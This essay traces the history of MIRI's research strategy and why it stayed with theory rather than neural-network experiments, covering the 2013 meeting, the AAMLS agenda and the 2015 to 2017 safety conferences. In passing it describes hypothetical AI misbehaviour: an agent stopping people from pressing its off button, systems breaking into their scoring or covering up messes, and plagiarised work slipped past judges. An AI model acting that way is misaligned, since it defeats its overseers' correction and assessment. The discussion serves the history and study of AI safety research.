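Near the end of the meeting, Yudkowsky asked for a goal-directed agent that would not stop people from pressing its off button. Steinhardt suggested a program that always halts on a certain input. Yudkowsky found this uninteresting, because the halting rule would belong to the machine the mind ran on, and the mind would build itself a new machine without the rule as soon as it could. Steinhardt said this meant "presupposing pretty strong assumptions about what an AI will look like", and called standard decision theory a bad framework for AI. Yudkowsky replied that his assumptions were very mainstream.

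Karnofsky had also thought, earlier, that the discussion assumed somebody would give an AI a utility function to maximize without many chances to test the system first. Yudkowsky answered a similar point by saying that an AI could start out as "a big soup of heuristics" and later turn itself into something like an agent with a utility function. Steinhardt and Amodei disagreed.

That belief makes it seem unimportant whether an AI was originally built as a neural network or as something else. The exchange is therefore some of the best evidence for the framing explanation, especially since Yudkowsky had no need to simplify and was talking to people who challenged him. It is not quite conclusive, because nobody at the meeting proposed an experiment for him to turn down.

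### How MIRI chose its problems in 2015

Soares explained in *MIRI's Approach* (2015) how MIRI looked for research problems. Its researchers asked what they would be "unable to solve, even if the challenge were far simpler", for example if they had plenty of computing power and the AI had a very simple goal. They then applied three filters:

- **Tractable:** researchers can do productive mathematical work on the problem now.
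- **Uncrowded:** people who are making AI more capable are unlikely to solve it along the way.
- **Critical:** people cannot safely leave the problem to an AI unless they have already solved it themselves.

Soares gave the example of programming a Jupiter-sized computer that controls factories and laboratories to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond here means carbon atoms that are each bonded to four others. The program has to model the world, predict the outcomes of various plans, and rank those outcomes by how much diamond they contain.

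Programmers already knew how to solve some related tasks with unlimited computing power. Suppose an indestructible box shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. A program can treat every possible program up to some length as a hypothesis about how the box works. It discards the hypotheses that conflict with its observations, gives more weight to the simpler ones that remain, and chooses the answers they predict will score best. It needs only the predicted scores, not an understanding of the hypotheses. The box has to be indestructible because the program might otherwise get the highest score by breaking in and changing the scoring.

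The program in the diamond problem receives no score. It has to look inside its own model of the world, find the carbon atoms and count the right bonds. It also has to keep recognising diamond after it learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Nobody knew how to write such a program, even for a computer with unlimited power, so Soares thought some basic ideas were missing.

Deep learning made it practical to solve problems that people could already solve in principle. Soares called it "very powerful and exciting", but considered such problems less urgent for safety. He did not suggest that MIRI lacked the equipment to work on them. He mentioned that it had only three researchers, but as a limit on how many problems they could tackle, not on which kind.

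Soares supported this approach with the history of chess programs. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could in principle play perfectly, and 46 years later Deep Blue beat the world champion. Soares argued that a programmer who knew only what Poe knew would not have been ready to write a practical chess program. But theory does not always come first, and Soares also observed that researchers were improving neural networks without a theory of why they worked so well.

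Soares thought that trial and error would be too dangerous with a superintelligence. He cited a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a program that imitates evolution to design an oscillating circuit. One of the resulting circuits acted as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Bird and Layzell would have missed this if they had tested the circuit only in a simulation without radio signals. The example supports Soares's point that tests can leave out something important. However, they discovered the problem by experimenting on a simple system, and MIRI was not doing experiments of that kind.

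Readers with a machine learning background objected in the comments. One proposed testing safety long before superintelligence, for example on a population of 100 childlike AIs, and developing the safest designs further. Another argued that MIRI was working on the wrong problem because it assumed unlimited computing power. A program with unlimited power can keep a single, perfectly detailed model of the world, so it has to find diamond among the particles. A real system would switch between rough and detailed models and would need to match them up. Anyone who wanted to build general AI would have to solve that matching problem, probably through experiments. If so, the diamond problem fails MIRI's own requirement that a problem be uncrowded.

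In reply to the first reader, Soares imagined asking a programmer from the future how general AI builds its model of the world. He strongly expected the programmer to explain the algorithm step by step. He also considered the answer "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time", which has proved much closer to the truth.

### Neglectedness and comparative advantage

Whether a field is crowded matters because the first people to work on a problem tend to solve its easiest parts. A simple model divides the importance of a research area by the number of people already in it to get the value of one more researcher. These numbers are invented:

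| Research area | Importance | Researchers | Value of one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks in general | 100 | 2,000 | 0.05 |
| Agent foundations | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Safety failures of neural networks | 10 | 2 | 5 |

A new researcher who compares only the first two rows should choose agent foundations, where one more person is worth 20 times as much, even though neural networks are ten times as important. The researcher can make this choice without doubting deep learning, because the more certain it is that companies will put many people to work on neural networks, the less a small non-profit can add.

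The third row reverses the result. Thousands of people were working on neural networks in 2014, but hardly anyone was studying how they might fail in ways that matter for advanced AI. Agent foundations is still the better choice only if the third area's importance is below 2, a fifth of the figure for agent foundations. MIRI could defend such a low figure by arguing that failures in small networks reveal little about superintelligence, but then the argument from neglectedness would depend on a view of what advanced AI will be like.

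Comparative advantage also favoured theory for mathematicians. Suppose a mathematician can produce four useful theorems or one useful experiment in a year, and an engineer can produce one theorem or four experiments. Together they produce 2.5 of each if they both divide their time equally, but four of each if they specialise.

But specialising brings this gain only if the engineer also works on safety, and by Farquhar's estimates, no company or university was paying engineers to do that in 2014. If nobody else will run the first safety experiment, and that experiment is worth more than four theorems, the mathematician should run it despite being bad at experiments.

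### Dewey's critique and MIRI's answer

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published a critique of the core of agent foundations, research that sought a complete description, from first principles, of how an AI should reason and make decisions. In Dewey's summary, MIRI argued that advanced AI will have enormous effects and that people may at some point be unable to intervene. MIRI concluded that builders should work out the description first, because without it they would make many mistakes, and even a minor one could be catastrophic.

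Dewey agreed with much of this, but thought such research, once mature, had only about a 10 percent chance of significantly helping people build safe AI if other safety research also went ahead, and about a 20 percent chance if there was little other safety research. He had found no case where a complete description of this kind had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. The best-known such description is AIXI, which describes an ideal learner with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told Dewey that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered this much less than MIRI was hoping for.

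He also found it discouraging that so few AI researchers supported the work. He admitted that judging work by its support among experts could mislead, because he thought MIRI's decision theory research was good philosophy even though few philosophers had taken it up.

Dewey saw more promise in training AI systems to reason as people do, from human examples and feedback. Such a system would not need to understand human values perfectly. If it learned to ask its users what to do and to avoid manipulating them, they could correct its other mistakes. If builders did need a deeper theory, they would probably learn this in time from failures in earlier systems.

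Soares replied that he did not expect anyone to prove an AI's code safe. He said most serious flaws would not cause a catastrophe, because the system would not work or its developers would easily see that it was unsafe. He feared that developers would discover such flaws late and be unable to fix them in a reasonable time. He compared this to a small decision in the early 1970s about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes. He argued that basic theory would help developers avoid such mistakes early on. This is a good argument for thinking ahead, but programmers learned how much that decision mattered by using C, which suggests that experience with real systems helps too.

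By this time the two sides were no longer mainly arguing about deep learning's prospects. Dewey was unsure how much he and MIRI disagreed about whether the theory would apply to the first advanced systems. He thought the main difference might be that MIRI saw no other safety research that could make up for a lack of theory. This fits a deliberate preference for theory better than a belief that neural networks were irrelevant. However, the exchange took place after AlphaGo and AAMLS, MIRI's 2016 machine learning agenda, so MIRI's reasons may have changed since 2013.

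Dewey doubted MIRI's picture of AI but still wanted Open Philanthropy to support some of this work, partly because other funders and researchers were more likely to neglect it than other safety research.

### The fear of speeding AI up

Safety research can do harm if it speeds up dangerous AI more than it speeds up a solution. Suppose researchers need 10 more years to learn how to make general AI safe, and somebody will build it in 12. They have two years to spare. A hands-on project that saves them six months but brings general AI a year closer cuts that margin to a year and a half.

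In 2013, Yudkowsky was already worried about speeding up AI. At a meeting that October, Amodei recalled him saying several times that efforts to make science more honest, which Amodei and Steinhardt supported, might be harmful because they would speed up AI more than Friendly AI. Yudkowsky answered that this was harder to argue for scientific debates, but that news of academic growth had lately left him unsure whether to be pleased. Muehlhauser asked whether researchers should work on Friendly AI in secret, since others could use the knowledge to build general AI.

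But these remarks were about science in general and the theory of Friendly AI. Nobody cited the risk of speeding up AI as a reason not to train neural networks. By MIRI's reasoning, publishing a breakthrough in the theory of intelligence could be more dangerous than publishing another small study of image networks, so this risk was not clearly a reason to prefer theory to experiments. Researchers worried about it could also have kept their experiments private, and a safety group that retrained AlexNet in 2014 would have taught the industry nothing new.

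There is little evidence that worry about speeding up AI explains why MIRI ran no neural network experiments in 2013 or 2014. MIRI published its main theoretical results, including logical induction, through 2016. Soares's three filters in 2015 did not include the risk of speeding up AI, and he called the problems that deep learning could solve less urgent rather than dangerous. MIRI began private research in 2017 and made nondisclosure its default in 2018. The worry may well have influenced what it published from then on.

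Researchers who hold back may leave little record of it, however. In a comment on Ngo's *What just happened?*, a researcher at a small group called ACS recalled that its members discussed several ways of making language models more capable in early 2023, but published nothing about them because the ideas would obviously speed up AI. The group got almost no credit for holding back, and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Somebody in 2014 may likewise have dropped an experiment without writing down why. But MIRI's leaders discussed their fears about publishing quite openly, so it would be odd if they had hidden this one.

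### The dispute over Ngo's retrospective

Ngo's essay is largely about how safety researchers' hands-on work sped up AI development. Amodei pushed OpenAI to build larger language models, partly arguing that safety research needed them. Other safety researchers trained such models on human feedback. OpenAI's labellers preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to answers from a model with 175 billion weights trained only to imitate good answers. Some researchers also worked on WebGPT, a model that looked things up online, because they hoped this would make its answers more honest. ChatGPT grew out of both projects, and its launch in 2022 brought many billions of dollars into AI.

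Paul Christiano, who worked on training from human feedback, has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo replies that labellers' preference for a smaller model trained on human feedback suggests otherwise. But Beth Barnes pointed out to Ngo that this model had trained on labellers' judgements, so the comparison probably exaggerates how good it was. Christiano has also argued that faster early progress uses up the easy improvements and slows later progress. Ngo objects that people can use this argument to justify speeding up almost any part of AI development.

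If Ngo is right, people who feared hands-on safety work in 2014 had good reason to, but the fear may not have influenced what they worked on. Ngo doubts that it was "very action-guiding for MIRI", and cites as evidence the question Soares used to find problems, which has nothing to do with the pace of AI. In a 2018 dialogue by Yudkowsky, the character who speaks for him also warns against looking for direct links between MIRI's research and its applications. Ngo's doubt seems to conflict with MIRI's nondisclosure policy, which Ngo attributes to fear of making AI more capable. But the fear could have been in the background at first and become important later, which is roughly what Ngo believes.

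Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these discussions, replied that Ngo had been too lenient towards MIRI. He said MIRI had planned for years to build a self-improving Friendly AI itself, with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. Ngo asked for evidence that this was still the plan in 2016. Dai replied that MIRI had stated the plan around 2013 and that he could find no clear retraction until much later. He also remembered Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, telling him some time after 2016 that MIRI was recruiting for a serious effort towards general AI. Dai added that by 2016 MIRI was turning to a more limited AI that would carry out a specific task to make the world safer.

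Ngo also argued that MIRI's plan would have failed harmlessly, because it began with theory and MIRI would have built nothing unless the theory succeeded. This answers the charge that the plan was dangerous, but it doesn't show that MIRI had no such plan. In a later essay, Ngo accepts that MIRI seems to have wanted to build general AI based on agent foundations.

The 2013 transcript partly supports Dai. Yudkowsky described MIRI's mission as "just go do it", because the rest of civilisation was not handling the problem. But he added that the work did not have to happen in MIRI's basement, and he seemed willing to leave it to another project that was careful enough. Muehlhauser called it "quite a reasonable objection" that a non-profit could hardly build Friendly AI before the rest of the world built general AI. The aim of building a safe AI from scratch is therefore well documented for 2013,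 but it is less certain that MIRI planned to build it itself. The evidence for 2016 is mostly one second-hand recollection.

*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, another 2026 reply to Ngo, explains why such a plan could seem necessary. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that the future might depend mainly on whichever artificial mind first became able to improve itself. If so, careful people must either stop everyone else from building one or build it first. The reply argues that safety researchers may never have had enough influence to stop anyone, so Ngo may be blaming them for choices they did not have. It also suggests that their ideas were very hard to pass on without experimental results. MIRI's three filters did not include this drawback of avoiding experiments.

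A plan to build AI from scratch explains MIRI's early choices better than fear of speeding AI up. A group with such a plan has little reason to study other people's neural networks, even if it expects those networks to succeed. Muehlhauser said something close to this in 2013. The plan also makes MIRI's later secrecy harder to interpret, because a group that wants to build general AI first has a reason to hide its methods from competitors, whether or not it worries about the pace of AI.

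### How far these reasons depended on framing

Whether a problem is uncrowded depends mainly on what other researchers are doing, so someone can judge it without assuming that advanced AI will be an ideal maximizer. Judging whether a problem is critical requires some expectation of what advanced AI will be like, since the answer depends on what people could safely leave to it. The tractability filter excluded experiments by definition, because a problem passed only if researchers could do useful mathematics on it. This filter may reflect the skills and tastes of MIRI's researchers as much as any theory of AI.

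MIRI's initial question, which assumed unlimited computing power, probably did more than its later filters to keep neural networks off its list. Many neural network failures come from limited data and computing power. For example, an image network mistakes a panda for a gibbon because it has learned an imperfect shortcut. Researchers who start by assuming unlimited computing power remove much of what makes these systems fail, and may never get as far as asking whether many others are already working on the problem.

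The plan to build AI from the ground up depended on a similar assumption, that a superintelligence would rewrite itself in pursuit of a goal, so a small early error could become permanent. Steinhardt and Amodei had little reason to avoid neural networks, because Steinhardt thought builders could add safety later and Amodei saw no need to control the lowest levels of a system, such as its perception.

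The people at the 2013 meeting heard the same arguments and took AI risk seriously. But Amodei and Steinhardt, who questioned the picture of an ideal maximizer, later helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", while MIRI continued with theory. This comparison is imperfect because Steinhardt was already training as a machine learning researcher and Amodei soon joined a deep learning laboratory. Christiano is a better test because he had a background in theoretical computer science, took part in MIRI's workshops and was still developing a result from one of them at the time of the meeting. By 2016 he was arguing that researchers should focus on AI built with existing methods. He then went to OpenAI to work on neural networks, so in his case, at least, a theorist's training did not prevent the change.

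## MIRI's attempts to work on machine learning, 2016 to 2020

MIRI twice tried to move closer to machine learning. In 2016 it started AAMLS, a research agenda on systems similar to those of the time, and in 2017 it began looking for engineers. Neither attempt seems to have led to much hands-on work with neural networks, although MIRI had staff with machine learning backgrounds and in 2017 raised almost three times what it spent. A lack of resources therefore does little to explain why MIRI didn't do more of this work after 2016.

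### Why MIRI wrote the AAMLS agenda

MIRI started its machine learning agenda because of deep learning's success. In May 2016 MIRI (2016) announced that fairly simple methods inspired by neural networks now looked "very powerful and general", so it would study what to do if similar methods led to general AI. Its slides for a workshop that August also assumed general AI might arrive within 20 years. Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, half of the research team, planned to spend most of their time on the agenda for at least a year.

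MIRI hoped that machine learning researchers would find these problems easier to take up than its work on logic. Paul Christiano had suggested some of the ideas, and MIRI had discussed them with Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. So MIRI was in contact with people who knew how to run experiments.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) described eight problems. One was how a system can notice that its training examples do not settle a question. The paper illustrated this with an old parable about an army that trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. In the story, all the Soviet tanks were photographed on sunny days and all the American tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. A safer system would notice that it had never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy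 day and ask somebody about it.

One existing method starts with a list of possible rules, such as "sunny means Soviet" or "this shape of turret means Soviet". It classifies a picture only when every rule that fits the examples so far gives the same answer. Otherwise it asks a person, whose answer eliminates at least one rule. With 1,000 rules, one of them correct, the method asks at most 999 questions and never makes a mistake.

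A neural network can represent far too many rules for this method to work. A network with a million weights, each limited to two values, would have 2^1,000,000 possible rules, a number with about 300,000 digits. Taylor and colleagues suggested looking for versions of the method that would work with neural networks, and asked which guarantees would still hold.

Another problem was how people can judge work that is easier to fake than to check. A system that earns a high score whenever a human reader likes its novel could copy an existing novel and change the wording enough that even a reader much cleverer than the system would not notice. Christiano had suggested training the system to include a report with each novel, listing the works it had borrowed from. But nobody knew what such a report should contain in general, since the system might cheat in a way its designers had not thought of.

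### A theoretical agenda about machine learning

MIRI wanted AAMLS to produce "formal models and theoretical tools", according to its August strategy update (MIRI (2016)). In the same update, MIRI advertised for a type theorist and for researchers with strong mathematical intuitions, but not for anyone to train neural networks.

The standard Taylor and colleagues set for a solution also favoured theory, because even a successful experiment on a small network could not meet it. They wanted guarantees such as "the system makes zero significant mistakes" after a certain period, and solutions that would keep working in far more capable systems. They rejected a method that is right 95 percent of the time, because a single error could be disastrous.

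"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published the same summer, covered nearly the same problem as the tank story under another name. Its stated focus was "the empirical study of practical safety problems in modern machine learning systems", so researchers interested in this problem did not have to choose theory. Taylor and colleagues cited new work by Gal and Ghahramani on how neural networks can estimate their own uncertainty. A researcher could have trained a small classifier on a biased set of pictures and checked whether this method gave a warning, using roughly as much computing power as retraining AlexNet. MIRI's agenda is weak evidence on whether a lack of computing power was holding it back, because most of the planned work needed none.

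### What came of it

Soares scored MIRI's progress each year from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), and compared the scores with his earlier predictions. MIRI placed most AAMLS work under error tolerance and value specification, the last two rows here:

| Research area | Predicted for 2016 | Actual in 2016 | Predicted for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty, and reasoning by an agent that is part of the world | 5 | 5 | 2 |
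| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| How an agent can trust a smarter successor | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Only the two areas connected with AAMLS were scored as falling short in 2016. The scores are one person's judgement, and theorems are easier to recognise as progress than a better understanding of a vague problem. But *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018), written by an outsider who had thought the turn towards machine learning a mistake, also found from MIRI's publications that most of MIRI's work was still agent foundations.

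### Taylor's explanation

Taylor, who led the agenda, wrote a personal rather than official statement, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (2017), explaining what had gone wrong. Around March 2016, Taylor had come to think that safety researchers should spend more time on machine learning, and some colleagues had begun to expect general AI sooner. Taylor drew up the list of problems after talking to Yudkowsky, Christiano, Soares and others. A year later, Taylor's work on the tank problem looked like a dead end. Researchers understood many of the other problems slightly better, but still vaguely, and had made no concrete progress towards solving them.

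Taylor thought the main reason was that the problems were very hard. The team had picked them because they were important and seemed like they might be solvable. The team usually argued that an existing method had a flaw that humans somehow avoided, so a better method should exist. MIRI had felt much more strongly that answers were within reach when it chose its agent foundations problems. The AAMLS researchers were also "going for the throat", as Taylor put it. They assumed that powerful learning systems were already available and looked for ways to make them safe, so they faced the hardest parts of the whole problem at once.

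The problems were also hard to solve through theory alone, probably because nobody had a clear mathematical standard for a solution. For example, one of the eight problems was how to give a system a goal about the world instead of about its sensors. A system meant to bring somebody lunch might instead make an object that looks like a sandwich to the camera and weighs the right amount. Taylor was not sure that this problem had a recognisable mathematical statement. In agent foundations, researchers could more easily recognise a good solution.

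Taylor admitted to a strong personal preference for theory over experiments, and was unsure whether it would be a good preference for the field as a whole. The last part of the explanation is the frankest. Taylor was officially in charge of AAMLS but "mostly did other things":

- **Around September 2016:** the mathematics of logical induction, and the paper on it.
- **November and December 2016:** why Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed.
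- **January and February 2017:** whether an ideal method of learning from evidence could itself give rise to harmful agents.
- **February to April 2017:** strategy, and how groups of people form beliefs.

(The post dates the last two to 2016, evidently by mistake.) Taylor thought this was mostly the right choice, but conceded that it made the official story "somewhat misleading".

Taylor had also come to see the central problems as needing new philosophical ideas before anyone could state them mathematically. Taylor had become warier of choosing research that outsiders could understand, because people who cannot tell good safety research from bad will often reward the bad. Taylor still recommended the paper to newcomers.

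Taylor did not mention money, computers, access to models, a lack of engineers, ridicule from machine learning researchers, doubts about deep learning or fear of speeding AI up. This omission is only moderately strong evidence against those causes, because a researcher who prefers theory would hardly notice a shortage of graphics cards. It is less informative than Taylor's decision, when theoretical work on the problems stalled, to move to other theoretical problems rather than run experiments on the same ones. Taylor's explanation is also more credible than most recollections of this period, because it is unflattering to Taylor and was written within months of the events.

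### Who left, and when

AAMLS depended on very few people, so losing them could have ended it. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) reports that MIRI reduced its work on the agenda because it had proved "less obviously tractable" than the others, and that the AAMLS researchers had moved on to other projects, on good terms. Their move caused the largest deviation from the year's planned spending, so they had evidently left the payroll. The review does not name them, but Taylor, at least, left in 2017.

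Departures are a poor explanation for the lack of progress, because the agenda had stalled before its leader left. Taylor had turned to other topics by September 2016 and was still at MIRI in April 2017, working on the theory of ideal reasoners. The departures may explain why nobody revived the agenda. But MIRI hired four other researchers in 2017 whose interests were in agent foundations, so it could have looked for replacements if it had wanted to continue.

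### The search for engineers

MIRI changed its strategy in April 2017, partly because of AlphaGo. Its staff were impressed that existing techniques had met "surprisingly few obstacles" in such a hard game, rather than by any new idea in the program. They now thought general AI was moderately more likely to arrive before 2035, and that if it came early, it was more likely to resemble the machine learning of the day.

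MIRI responded by looking for software engineers to build and test safety ideas related to machine learning. By December, MIRI (2017) wanted to hire about ten research staff within two years, mostly engineers, particularly ones with machine learning experience. Its first two engineers were Jesse Liptrap, a mathematician who had worked on Google's database of facts, and Nick Tarleton, the former lead architect of a search start-up. MIRI did not mention either of them having machine learning experience.

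MIRI's new projects were meant to replace deep learning, although they looked like a turn towards it. MIRI wanted a foundation for AI other than gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. Soares (2018) explained in *2018 Update* that the replacement should be understandable and controllable from the start. The team wrote programs, often in Haskell, to test its intuitions. The team was "not particularly focused on deep neural networks", and applicants no longer needed a background in machine learning. Soares warned that anyone not excited by logical induction would probably not be excited by the new work either.

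MIRI later called these projects engineering-heavy, which is accurate, but the programming did not necessarily involve hands-on machine learning. As MIRI described them, the projects were closer to agent foundations research done in code. MIRI kept most of the results private, so some of its engineers may have trained neural networks without the public knowing.

Soares accepted that deep learning was powerful, and its progress alarmed many people at MIRI. But he thought even large improvements in the reliability of current systems would not help enough, because a general AI built on similar principles would still be too opaque to make safe. Yet if general AI was coming sooner and would probably resemble current systems, MIRI had less time to carry out its plan of inventing an alternative, developing it and persuading others to use it.

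### Why MIRI gave the projects up

Hiring was slow at first. By November 2018, MIRI had added two of the ten new research staff it wanted. Its *2018 in review* (2019) counted three by the following May, including Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer. By December 2019, MIRI had added eight, with a ninth about to start, for a total research staff of 20.

Some of the later recruits knew deep learning. MIRI reported that Jeremy Schlatter had contributed to OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, that Evan Hubinger had interned at OpenAI, and that Seraphina Nix had researched deep reinforcement learning. MIRI also gave its staff a lot of freedom. Kmett, who described working "around the edges" of MIRI's projects, wrote that Soares gave him wide latitude in choosing what to do.

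Hubinger used that freedom to study machine learning systems. He helped write a 2019 paper on how a trained network might come to pursue goals of its own, and in 2020 he compared 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, most of which relied on machine learning. MIRI welcomed this work, so its theory did not stop people there from thinking about neural networks, though both papers offered analysis rather than experiments.

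Soares reported in late 2019 that progress had been slower than expected. He said he was still becoming less confused every week but had hoped for more exciting results by then. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he wrote that the project had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. The project was also moving too slowly given how soon they expected general AI. Some staff then left because MIRI was abandoning work that had suited them.

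MIRI was not short of money. It had raised over $6 million that year and chose to put off a formal fundraiser until its plans were clearer. The failure did not push MIRI towards deep learning, and it expected that its next projects would probably not resemble what was popular elsewhere. According to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update*, MIRI scaled back its ambitions for alignment research in 2021 and 2022, soon after receiving major donations.

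### Money, staff or framing

Money helped MIRI start the engineering projects. In 2015 it had told donors that it would try a second approach if it could afford one, and Soares wrote that the new work was in that spirit. But MIRI spent the new funds on an alternative to neural networks rather than on experiments with them, which suggests that lack of money was not what had kept it from working on them.

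A lack of trained people is only a slightly better explanation. MIRI took two years to recruit eight people, so hiring probably slowed the engineering. But both attempts had at least a few people who could have trained a network, and their arrival did not change MIRI's main direction.

The framing explanation correctly predicts that a group with money and skills will run few experiments if it keeps its old theory. In its simplest form, though, it is wrong about MIRI after 2015. MIRI no longer thought neural networks were irrelevant, since AAMLS assumed that advanced AI might be built from them. MIRI's picture of AI seems to have discouraged experiments by raising its standard for a solution. If a powerful system will find and exploit any flaw in its goal, only a very strong guarantee is good enough, and tests on weak systems look like a distraction.

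However, people can want strong guarantees for other reasons. An engineer designing a nuclear reactor wants them without thinking of the reactor as an ideal agent. Taylor's explanation points more directly to a taste for theory, and MIRI's recruitment through mathematics workshops made it likely that whoever led AAMLS would share that taste. The case is therefore much more useful for distinguishing theory from resources as explanations than for distinguishing theoretical framing from a deliberate preference for theory.

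### Whether the problems were premature

Taylor's team may have failed because the AAMLS problems came too early for the technology. No system in 2016 could write a passable novel, let alone plagiarise one cleverly, so researchers had nothing realistic on which to test the idea of a truthful report. If so, a team of keen experimentalists would not have got much further.

This explains some of the eight problems well, but not the tank problem, which ordinary image classifiers already had. It also does not explain the projects of 2017 to 2020, when networks were improving every year and MIRI was trying to do without them.

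### How much one organisation can show

MIRI employed over a quarter of the field's researchers in 2015, so its choices directly account for part of the delay. But it had committed to mathematics years earlier, so theoretical framing should explain more there than almost anywhere else. Its history does little to explain why a student could not find a supervisor, or why academics dropped out of FLI's grant competition. Taylor was only one of the people who worked on AAMLS, and LaVictoire or Critch might have given different reasons.

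Both attempts also began more than three years after AlexNet, when MIRI was much better off than before. Even if its leaders had wanted to train neural networks in 2013, they would first have had to find someone who could.

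## Before and after the meetings and new safety teams of 2015 to 2019

Paul Christiano, who had worked on agent foundations, joined OpenAI in January 2017 and published a deep learning experiment five months later. Moves like this suggest that jobs and machine learning colleagues contributed to the turn to deep learning. But Christiano had sketched a similar experiment before he moved. Laurent Orseau, a theorist who joined DeepMind, at first wrote more theory there. The 2015 meetings that introduced safety researchers to machine learning researchers did not quickly change what MIRI did.

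### Puerto Rico and the open letter

Nearly 80 people appear in the group photograph from the meeting in San Juan on 2 to 5 January 2015, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Soares and Christiano came from the AI safety side. DeepMind's three founders helped organise the meeting, and Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's developers, attended. Legg and Yudkowsky sat on a panel about whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction. The organisers kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's statements without permission, which probably made it easier to discuss a subject that many colleagues mocked. The sessions covered economics, law, how to create human-level AI and what might follow, but none was about how to do safety research.

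Soares had expected to argue at the Puerto Rico meeting about whether superintelligent machines were a serious risk at all. In MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), he recalled that people there quickly agreed that many challenges lay ahead. He was writing just before a fundraiser, and the people who attended a meeting on the future of AI were not a random sample of the field.

Over 8,000 people signed the open letter that followed. It called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", a phrase people could endorse without taking a view on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists Hinton, LeCun and several MIRI researchers among the prominent signatories. Bengio signed too, although at about that time he was playing down the risk when he spoke to his own laboratory.

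The letter described AI research as building "intelligent agents" and linked intelligence to economic ideas of rationality. Leaders of deep learning thus signed a description of AI quite close to MIRI's, and thinking of AI this way had not kept them from training neural networks. They probably didn't study the letter's background paragraph before signing, but none of them seems to have found the description strange.

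*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), a longer document, listed research that the letter's supporters might do. For the long term, it mostly kept the older agenda of decision theory, logical uncertainty and corrigibility. It cited six of MIRI's technical reports and mentioned neural networks only in passing. It also called for some experiments, for example on how a system's learned version of a human concept carries over to a radically new situation, and on simple systems that try to gather resources or protect themselves. Researchers could therefore find support in it for either hands-on work or proving theorems.

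### The workshops, and Asilomar in 2017

The main American AI association held its first workshop on safety and ethics in 2015, and Soares expected two other large conferences to hold their first safety sessions that year. At a 2016 workshop of NIPS, the machine learning conference, David Krueger of the Montreal deep learning group presented a paper with Jan Leike, Owain Evans and John Salvatier about agents that incur a penalty when they choose to see their rewards. Leike and Evans both had posts at FHI, and such a collaboration would have been unusual two years earlier.

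MIRI responded to the Puerto Rico conference by expanding its existing work. It ran six summer workshops and a fellowship to find people who could do "MIRI-style" research, and helped organise a conference on decision theory at Cambridge. Its machine learning agenda came sixteen months after Puerto Rico. If MIRI had kept to mathematics mainly because it knew too few machine learning researchers, meeting dozens of them in Puerto Rico should have changed its plans sooner.

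The next large meeting took place at Asilomar in California in January 2017. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists over 150 attendees, about twice as many as in Puerto Rico. The Asilomar attendees included Bengio, LeCun and Andrew Ng. The meeting began with a two-day workshop where holders of FLI's grants presented work on learning human values, verification and handling uncertainty. Amodei, Leike and Yudkowsky were on a panel about what could go wrong with general AI, and a few days later Amodei, Soares, Legg and Krakovna discussed a technical research agenda.

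Attendees at the Asilomar conference agreed on 23 principles. Small groups commented on a draft, and the organisers then surveyed all participants on each version. The Future of Life Institute kept only principles that at least 90 percent supported. That threshold excluded anything contentious, and the final list favoured neither theory nor experiments. The conference came too late to have started the turn to deep learning, since "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had come out half a year earlier.

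### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Most of this paper's six authors worked in machine learning. Dario Amodei had a doctorate in physics and had helped lead a speech recognition project at Baidu before joining Google Brain, where Christopher Olah and Dan Mané also worked. John Schulman was a reinforcement learning researcher at OpenAI, and Jacob Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford. Only Christiano, then at Berkeley, came from theoretical computer science. He and Steinhardt had attended the Puerto Rico conference, but it did not start their interest in AI risk, which both had been discussing since at least 2013.

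Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office, and suggested experiments for each:

| Problem | What the robot might do | A suggested experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is faster | An agent moves a block past vases, in a new layout each time |
| Reward hacking | Cover up messes so that it cannot see them | An agent has a way to distort what it perceives |
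| Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone because it can rarely ask | An agent learns Atari games while seeing few of its rewards |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | Toy worlds with dangers that a careful agent could predict |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaner in an office | A speech recogniser reports when noise or an accent confuses it |

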